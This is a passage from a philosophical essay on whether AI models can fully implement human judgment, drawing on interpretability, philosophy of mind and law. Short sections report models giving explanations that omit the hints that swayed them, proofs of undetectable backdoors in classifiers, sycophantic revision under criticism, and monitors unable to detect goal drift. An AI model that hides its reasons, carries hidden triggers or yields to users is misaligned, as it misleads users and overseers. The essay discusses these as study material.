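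It also provides no direct evidence of how the judgments were made. Loru and colleagues write that the volunteers' preference for accuracy probably came from understanding what they read, and the model's from statistical correlations. But the volunteers gave only rankings, ratings and verdicts. The model also wrote summaries to explain its ratings, and for the English-language sites the researchers inferred the models' methods partly from keywords the models gave as reasons, but these explanations may be wrong.

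Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that similar answers conceal different processes. They divide judgment into seven stages and find a mismatch at each. For example, people start from what they see and hear, while a language model starts from text, so it may treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark when a person in the room would hear a threat. This is a good reason to test models on tone of voice, but such a test would reveal the difference in their responses.

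Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a model's writing as a random walk from word to word, which never arrives at a belief. The description also fits a person typing, since each word she might type next has some probability given what she has typed so far. It doesn't specify what produces those probabilities, which in her case includes her beliefs.

### Asking the machine for its reasons

If verdicts don't reveal how a model works, an evaluator can ask the model to explain itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer,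 it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to do addition in a different way.

Models' written reasoning also omits things that influenced their answers. In 2025, another Anthropic team, Yanda Chen and colleagues, put hints about the answers into multiple-choice questions. When a hint led Claude 3.7 Sonnet to change its answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. For DeepSeek's R1, the average was 39%.

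People also give mistaken reasons, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. A model's explanation can therefore help show whether it explains itself as people do, while being poor evidence of how it reaches its answers.

Models' ratings of their own answers are somewhat more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 38 tasks and, after each answer, asked them to rate it in several ways. The models were overconfident. Their ratings of how much effort a task had taken, or of their own ability, usually predicted mistakes as well as their stated confidence did, or better. On the easier tasks, the best rating separated right answers from wrong ones about 8 to 10 percentage points better than confidence did. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage.

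Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't claim that the models observe their own workings. A rating of effort might reflect only how hard such questions tend to be. An evaluator can still use it to decide which answers to check first, but not to determine whether her tests are missing any kind of case.

### Looking inside

An evaluator who can read a model's weights doesn't have to rely on the model's reports. She can watch what happens inside it as it answers, switch parts off and see what changes. Investigators found the two pathways for addition this way, and Zhou and colleagues found the attention components that were overriding the word "not". Such work can also settle questions that no number of verdicts could, such as whether a model looks up an answer, as Anna does, or works it out, as Ben does.

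Lindsey and colleagues reported that their methods gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model was doing. They studied one prompt at a time, so their results don't show that the model uses the same pathways for every sum.

Inspection may also fail against someone who wants to hide something. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can give it a secret trigger that no efficient tester could find by trying inputs. For certain simple kinds of network, even an efficient tester who can read all the weights could not find it. The proof doesn't cover inspection of today's large language models, but it shows that access to the weights isn't always enough to find every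 hidden exception.

Better tools may remove many of these limits. A complete account of how a model works would let an evaluator predict its responses to cases she has never tried, much as a programmer can by reading code. But she would also need to know how people respond to those cases, and since neuroscientists have no comparable account of human judgment, she would still have to rely on samples of what people do.

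### Nobody verifies people completely either

A defender of machine judgment can reply that people never meet this standard of proof with one another. A medical school tests its students on a few hundred cases and then lets them treat patients. Kripke's puzzle began with a person's sums, and the "quus" hypothesis fits a child's arithmetic homework as well as a machine's output. Turing replied similarly in 1950 to critics who said that only the machine could know whether it was thinking. By that standard, he wrote, nobody could know that anyone else thinks either, and people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

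The reply works against anyone who denies that a machine can judge merely because nobody can check all its judgments. By the same reasoning, no doctor or colleague could judge either. But the reply shows only that people attribute judgment to one another without checking all of it, not that anyone can verify a complete implementation.

Critics answer that people have good reason to trust a short test of another person. Humans have similar brains, senses and needs and grow up in similar ways, so a tester can infer a lot about one person from what she knows about others. Suppose 1,000 doctors passed an exam and 990 of them went on to handle unfamiliar cases well. Their record is a reason to trust the next doctor who passes, but a much weaker reason to trust a machine that passes, because the machine may lack abilities that every doctor has and no examiner thinks to test. Mancoridis and colleagues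 made the same point about keystone questions, which work only if the test-taker would misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

This difference between the two cases is real, but it is one of degree. Shared biology makes hidden differences between people less likely but doesn't rule them out. The chemist John Dalton was in his twenties before he realised that he saw colours differently from most people, and his 1794 lecture on it was one of the first scientific accounts of colour blindness. He had used colour words all his life without the people around him suspecting how differently he saw.

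A machine can also build up a track record. Millions of people may consult the same model in a month, so its developer can learn about its rare failures faster than a medical school learns about any one doctor's. That record would support trust in the model for the kinds of cases its users bring to it. When the developer changes the weights, it has to gather part of the evidence again, since the new version may fail where the old one did not. A doctor also changes as she gains experience, but her patients can rely on centuries of evidence about how people learn.

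## Is there more to judgment than its function?

Suppose testers had established that a machine responds as people would in every situation. Some philosophers think it still would not be judging. They disagree about what it would lack, and the answer determines whether the machine fully implements human judgment.

Besides its function, judgment might require an inner feature, such as a feeling, or an official status. A registrar who marries couples can have all three. Her role is to say the required words and to stop the ceremony if the groom already has a wife, which someone else could learn to do. She may also be moved, though nobody else need notice. She also holds an office, and an actor who says the same words on stage, and is just as moved, marries nobody because the state has not given him that status. A machine that lacks part of the role of judgment does not fully implement it. If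 it lacks only a feeling or an office, it may well implement the whole role, and the dispute is about whether that is enough for judgment.

### From calculation to caring

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, was alarmed when people who typed to it thought it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he contrasted judgment with calculation. In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), he wrote that "judgment" is the wrong word for what a computer does, because its decision is a logical process that can have only one outcome. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he thought that programmers could turn deciding into computation, but that choosing requires judgment, which can take account of things like emotions.

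The remark about a single outcome doesn't apply to language models, since their output usually depends partly on chance. But adding a random step to a calculation does not make it a choice. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) concludes that people can evaluate a model's outputs by moral norms, but that the model is not a proper subject of moral responsibility. A functionalist can agree that randomness doesn't make something a choice. On the functionalist view, someone chooses if they consider alternatives and would take a different one if they saw a good reason to. A machine could meet or fail this condition whether or not its last step is random.

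The philosopher John Haugeland gave another reason in 1979, when he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* explain that for Haugeland, a computer has no sense of self, so it cannot feel diminished as people do when they feel guilt, shame or embarrassment. He thought some of what people say makes sense only to someone who shares that vulnerability. Suppose a man tells a friend that he waved back at a stranger who was waving to somebody behind him. A listener who had never felt embarrassed might wonder why he mentioned it.

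If Haugeland is right, a machine without a self should misunderstand such stories, and a tester could notice. Language models can usually explain this one correctly, since people have written a great deal about embarrassment. So either understanding the story does not require a vulnerable self, or a machine can explain it correctly without understanding it. In the second case, the man's friend could not tell from the conversation that anything was missing.

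Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist (not the Smith who wrote with Landgrebe), developed these ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning" and included neural networks, because they too manipulate representations that somebody gives them. Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes a definition of judgment as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A program that allocates donated kidneys may have good ethical results without judgment in this sense. Smith (2017) wrote in the notice for a talk that ethical deliberation, "as opposed to ethical consequence", requires judgment.

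Smith explained the difference with a cup of coffee in *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American. If he seemed to see the cup leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk, or that his last drink wasn't coffee. Since impossible things don't happen, he would conclude that he had made a mistake and try to find it.

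Smith thought a system with judgment must treat the world, not its own inputs, as the authority on what is true. It must be ready to give up its way of dividing the world into things and kinds when that no longer makes sense of what happens. It must also care about getting things right, which he thought requires having something to lose.

### Which of Smith's conditions are roles?

Machines already do some of the checking Smith describes. A delivery robot whose camera shows a box hanging in mid-air can consult its laser scanner before it acts on the picture. Smith could answer that engineers decided in advance what the robot treats as suspicious. It is harder for a machine to give up its categories. People long counted whales as fish, and naturalists had to change the classification when they took seriously that whales breathe air and suckle their young. A machine that could never make such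 a change would be missing part of human judgment. A tester could discover this limitation from the machine's responses, so the ability to revise categories is part of judgment's functional role.

Caring also changes what people do. Smith says we entrust children to adults because a child in charge may allow a catastrophe and then protest that she did everything she was told. An adult who cares about the children will notice the smell of gas even if nobody told her to watch for it. She will also check again when no one is looking, and put up with some inconvenience to be sure. All of this is functional, and a machine that did none of it would respond differently from a caring person.

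In a 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Schrier illustrates Smith's point with a program that labels pictures of cats. Labeling a picture is different from refusing to label it because the label would put the cat on the dinner menu, while caring that the refusal might offend the host. Schrier thought that no existing algorithm could express moral outrage, even in principle. Language models now often refuse requests and give moral reasons, so refusal can't be the element that computers are missing. According to Schrier, that element may be "a body to suffer the consequences".

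It isn't obvious that judging requires having something at stake. A judge should have nothing to gain or lose from a stranger's sentence, and the law requires her to step aside if she does. A rabbit's life is at stake all day, but it exercises little judgment. Smith could reply that a judge should have no stake in who wins but should care about getting the verdict right, and he did say that judgment combines dispassion with commitment. But then a body at risk is only one possible source of that commitment. If a machine reliably gave up other goals to get things right, a functionalist would say that it cared, and that anything it still lacked was a feeling.

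*Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes the irony that philosophers used to deny that animals have minds because they cannot do things like mathematics, while many now deny that machines have minds because they lack the emotions and senses of animals. The two denials are consistent, since a mind might need both kinds of capacity, but they suggest that people choose the requirement after seeing who would meet it.

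People also fall short of Smith's standard. In a review of Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Elliott Hauser asks what Smith would say about racists and sexists, whose concepts plainly don't fit the world. A bored doctor may also read a scan correctly without caring much about it, yet in the ordinary sense she has judged that the bone is broken. Smith describes judgment as an ideal for people to aspire to, so a machine could implement the judgment people actually have without meeting that ideal.

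Smith did not think the obstacle was permanent. Schrier reports that Smith sympathised with materialist theories of mind and said several times that his arguments do not rule out a genuinely intelligent artificial system. His objection is that existing kinds of AI leave out part of what judgment does, and that more data and computing power will not supply the missing part. The objection therefore concerns whether an implementation is complete and how to build one.

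### The Chinese Room

John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) begins where Smith's ends, by supposing that the machine gives all the right answers. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him a story in Chinese about a customer who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. They then ask in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger. The man compares the shapes of the characters with those in his book, copies out the shapes the book prescribes, and passes back an answer that means "no".

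In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols to answer questions about a story, such as one about a customer who orders a hamburger. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that they are about a hamburger, or even that they are answers. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing the man lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. If judging that the customer didn't eat the hamburger requires understanding the story, then running a program isn't enough for judging either.

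According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of the machine, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this shows only that the English speaker doesn't understand. If asked in Chinese, the same man would write back that he understood perfectly, and he could discuss the customer's temper. Neither his English report nor his Chinese one can settle whether his head now contains a second subject who understands Chinese.

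According to the "robot reply", the room lacks contact with the world, and a program with a camera and arms could connect the word for hamburger with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would match these to other symbols that, unknown to him, moved the robot's arms, and he would understand no more than before. But a person who has the concept of a hamburger can usually pick one out on a table, and a system that only exchanges notes, like the original room, can't. The robot therefore comes closer to a complete implementation, even if it understands nothing.

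Searle thought that some machines can understand, because he regarded brains as biological machines. He held that understanding depends on what brains physically do rather than on the program they run. On his view, the Chinese room lacks an inner feature, and none of its answers will reveal this. A defender of AI can accept this and still expect a machine to perform every function of judgment. In notes from 1986 for a review of Haugeland's *Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy wrote that the theory behind AI is that computers can produce intelligent *behaviour*, not that intelligence is computation.

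Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), argued that suitably programmed computers can understand the symbols they manipulate. He thought that people who still ask whether machines *really* understand are arguing about definitions, although he added that an ethical question remains. He is right if two people agree on everything the machine does and experiences, and disagree only about whether to call it "understanding". But they may also disagree about whether the machine experiences anything, which a definition can't settle.

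### Answering for what one says

Another tradition looks for the missing element in relations between people rather than inside anyone's head. The American philosopher Robert Brandom credits Kant with the idea that judgments differ from the responses of simpler creatures because whoever makes a judgment is responsible for it. Someone might train a parrot to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. A woman who says the same words commits herself to the thing being coloured and not green, and anyone may ask her how she knows.

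*Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains the two terms that Brandom uses for this, commitment and entitlement. One commitment brings others with it, so someone who claims that a figure is rectangular must be prepared to justify that claim and must also accept that the figure is polygonal. An entitlement is the right to make a claim, and new facts can cancel it. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to say that a storm is probable, but perhaps not if the barometer is rising. In conversation, people keep track of what each of them has claimed and whether they were entitled to it, which Brandom compares to keeping score.

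Commitments matter because other people build on them. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to study language models that claim more than their evidence supports. Suppose a model writes that a drug "dramatically" shortens colds, when one small trial found a difference of half a day. A reader who trusts this may recommend the drug to her patients, and they may tell their friends. If a doctor had written it, her colleagues could ask her to defend or withdraw the claim. *Saying More Than They Know* objects that nobody will ever hold the model accountable for the conclusions people draw from its claim.

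Much of what Brandom describes is a functional role, because a system either does or fails to do things like draw consequences, give reasons and notice that a barometer reading has cancelled an entitlement. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) examines how much of this a language model could do. Brandom thinks that the meaning of a word like "red" involves seeing red things as well as drawing inferences, so a model trained only on text would not fit his theory. A model that also takes images might, which is close to the robot reply.

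*When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) gives three conditions for responsibility. Readers must be able to attribute the judgment to a person or body, that person or body must be able to give reasons for it, and counterexamples must be able to change the judgment. The paper adds that the important division is not between humans and machines. An official report written entirely by people fails all three conditions if the committee behind it is anonymous and nobody will explain or correct it.

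### Is responsibility a status?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that machines lack a social position rather than an ability. Making a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlement to speak. Language models produce sentences, but people decide whether the sentences are correct and bear responsibility for relying on them. Greater capability would not change this. Fenoglio accepts that, on his criterion, no behaviour could ever show that a model had made a commitment. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the position they lack.

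If he is right, a machine could do everything a responsible speaker does without being one. A functionalist will ask why people give one another this status. Nobody holds a baby responsible for anything, but parents start to hold a child to her promises once she can remember them and see what they require. The status roughly follows these abilities, and people withdraw some of it from adults who lose them. If a machine had all these abilities, it might be wise to refuse it the status for other reasons, but the refusal would not show that the machine lacked judgment.

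The case of a shipwrecked sailor also poses a problem for the view. Alone on an island, he judges that some berries are safe to eat. Nobody can challenge him, and if he is wrong, he will find out by eating them rather than from another person. Fenoglio, who relies on Wittgenstein here, could answer that the sailor learned what counts as "safe" from other people, and that they could still correct him if they arrived. That seems right, but it replaces an actual position among others with a history of learning from them and a readiness to accept their corrections, both of which a machine could have.

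Fenoglio also discusses an experiment in which language models developed conventions by interacting with one another. He denies that these conventions are the models' own norms, because their standing still depends on people who oversee and evaluate the system. His claim is fair for an experiment that people set up, but it would be harder to defend for machines that corrected one another over many years, and changed their behaviour as a result, without anyone watching.

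### Keeping a commitment

Whatever one thinks about status, current models lack parts of the role. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) lists several technical reasons they are hard to hold responsible, including that they carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, generate text partly at random, and tend to agree with the user. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on Monday whether to report a colleague for falsifying his expenses, and it advises her not to. On Tuesday she asks again in a new conversation, and it tells her that she must. A friend who did this would owe her an explanation, but the chatbot has no record of Monday's advice.

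Some products give a model a memory, but the model would also have to use it as a person does, by standing by what it said or explaining why it changed its mind. Sycophancy is a more serious gap, because revising under criticism means more than giving way. Testers could raise a good objection to 100 of a model's answers and a bad objection to another 100. If the model changes 90 answers in each group, it is responding to disagreement rather than to reasons. If it changes 90 after good objections and 10 after bad ones, it is doing much of what a responsible speaker does. Testers can measure this without settling whether the model has any standing.

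Judgments also affect what people do next. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared language models' judgments with those of participants in an earlier study. Both judged patients whose drinking, smoking, drug use or bad diet had contributed to their illness. Models that reason in steps were close to people in how responsible they held these patients for their disease and for losing access to care. Other models held them less responsible for both. All the models judged patients who had given up the habit more leniently. But the models did not base decisions about care on these judgments.

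If a model judges someone responsible but this changes nothing else the model does, the judgment plays only part of the role it plays in people. Refusing to let blame affect treatment may still be good. Many doctors hold this view, and a model could have learned it from them or from its developers. In that case, the models resemble some conscientious people more than the average participant.

Sanctions are the hardest part of the account to transfer to a machine, but some of them don't need to be painful. When a witness lies, people stop trusting her word, and they can do the same with a model that invents its sources. The witness wants to be believed, so she takes more care next time. A machine could implement that too, if losing trust led it to check its claims. It might feel no shame, and anyone who thinks a sanction must be painful will say it escaped punishment. Like Searle's objection,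 this one is about inner experience and does not identify anything the machine fails to do.

Haugeland thought that the commitment behind judgment gets its authority only from the person who makes it. Joseph Rouse, cited by Steven Crowell, borrows a comparison from Kierkegaard to object that such a commitment has only as much authority as a king in a country where revolution is legitimate. A person who can release herself from a commitment whenever she likes was never bound by it. This gives Brandom's followers a reason to include other people in the account, since they can refuse to release her. It also removes one reason to think that commitment must be private and inward, and therefore something a machine cannot have.

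### The judge's point of view

The law professor Joshua Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, concedes more to machines than most critics do. He assumes that they will eventually surpass people at every factual task, including predicting how judges will apply the law. He still thinks people may have a permanent role in legal decisions, for three reasons:

1. Legal and judicial practice requires moral judgment.
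2. Moral judgment requires a first-person perspective.
3. AI cannot have a first-person perspective.

Davis calls this the beginnings of an argument. He supports the first claim well. Legal theorists have argued for decades about whether morality is part of the law, but Davis shows that all sides accept that judges must sometimes make moral judgments. For example, a judge has to make one when deciding whether a contract is "unconscionable".

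For the second claim, Davis points out that machines get their values from people. Developers can give a machine general principles, or examples of right and wrong from which it learns a pattern. They could also have it adjust principles and examples to fit one another, but people would still have to supply both, along with rules for resolving conflicts between them. He doubts the result would last, because new circumstances may call for moral judgments not contained in the old ones.

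Children also get their first values from other people, and no one concludes that they never make moral judgments of their own. The worry about new circumstances is more serious, because if a machine could not extend its values to unfamiliar cases as people do, its verdicts would differ from theirs and the implementation would be incomplete. But Davis would need a further argument to show that a missing point of view caused this failure to generalise.

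"First-person perspective" can mean two things here. One is the role of the person who has to decide. A law clerk may ask how the judge will rule, but the judge has to ask how *to* rule. She can't answer by predicting her own decision, because there is nothing for her to predict until she decides. A machine that has to select an action is in a similar position. If its output is only a forecast, a human judge can ignore it, but if the output settles the case, the machine has done what the judge does. Davis also means consciousness and the experience of being a single self with free will, which may be inner features rather than a role.

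Davis's third claim depends on them. He suggests that the best scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the self don't fit with how it feels to make a decision, and that AI, as "a creature of science", may be unable to have that experience. The same reasoning would apply to people, who feel what it is like to decide even if scientific descriptions of the brain leave that out. A gap in scientific accounts of experience therefore can't show that machines lack it, though it does make it harder to find out whether they have it.

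Davis also reports an argument from reciprocity by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who hold that in a democracy anyone who passes judgment should be liable to judgment under the same law. A judge should be able to look at the defendant and think that their places might have been reversed. A computer can't truthfully think this, because it can't go to prison. Davis admits that the principle is already somewhat idealised, since judges and criminal defendants tend to come from very different parts of society. The principle also concerns the right to judge others rather than the ability to judge. A visitor with diplomatic immunity can form an excellent opinion about a trial she watches from the gallery, even though no court in the country could try her.

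### Who may decide?

Weizenbaum eventually argued from entitlement as well. In another passage that Berry quotes, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right. He insisted that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would reach even correct decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection to those bases is about process, so it would apply less to a machine that weighed the same considerations as a good judge. He also wrote that people do not *now* have any way of making computers wise, which leaves open the possibility that one day they will.

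Recent work on authority separates the two issues more clearly. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) examines what happens to organisations when machine assessments become very cheap (Jev is a commercial model that returns quick structured decisions to other software). Hill distinguishes prediction, evaluation, judgment and authorisation. When a bank considers a loan, for example, prediction means estimating how likely the borrower is to default, and evaluation means assessing the application against the bank's criteria. Judgment means deciding which considerations matter in this case, such as whether a recent illness excuses a missed payment. Authorisation means approving the loan, which requires the right to commit the bank's money.

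Machines can already do much of the predicting and evaluating. More predictions and evaluations don't necessarily give a bank better grounds for its decision. Hill cites a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Working out which considerations matter is judgment in the sense that Kant and Dreyfus discussed, and whether a machine can do it is a question about function. Authorisation, by contrast, requires more than the ability to judge. A loan officer is as good a judge of borrowers the day after she retires as she was the day before, but she can no longer approve a loan. A bank can also approve in advance every loan that meets certain conditions. When a machine then grants one of these loans, no person authorises it individually.

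*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgment is a structural requirement for autonomous AI. In its mathematical argument, a monitor that reads only a system's own records can't always tell whether the system has drifted from its goal, just as someone who reads only a paper's bibliography can't tell whether the cited works exist. This shows that the monitor needs outside information, but a human monitor with the same records would need it too, and a machine could look up the cited works. Li and colleagues agree that machines can take over such checks once people have validated them.

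They reserve for people and institutions the authority to set and revise a system's goals. They limit this claim to AI systems that serve human purposes, where it is close to true by definition, since a machine that could set its own purposes without anyone's authority would no longer serve human purposes. The claim leaves open how well the machine would judge if people gave it that authority.

The law currently places responsibility with people and organisations. Once the European Union's AI Act rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument. But the airline would probably also have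 been liable if a clerk had given the same advice, and clerks can judge, so its liability does not show that the chatbot cannot.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues want to preserve judgment "as an accountable human practice". People may have good reasons to want this even if a machine could implement all of judgment. They might want to vote out decision-makers, or think that citizens owe one another reasons that only a fellow citizen can give. Residents of a town may insist on electing their own council even though an outside consultant would write a better budget, for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the consultant has judgment.
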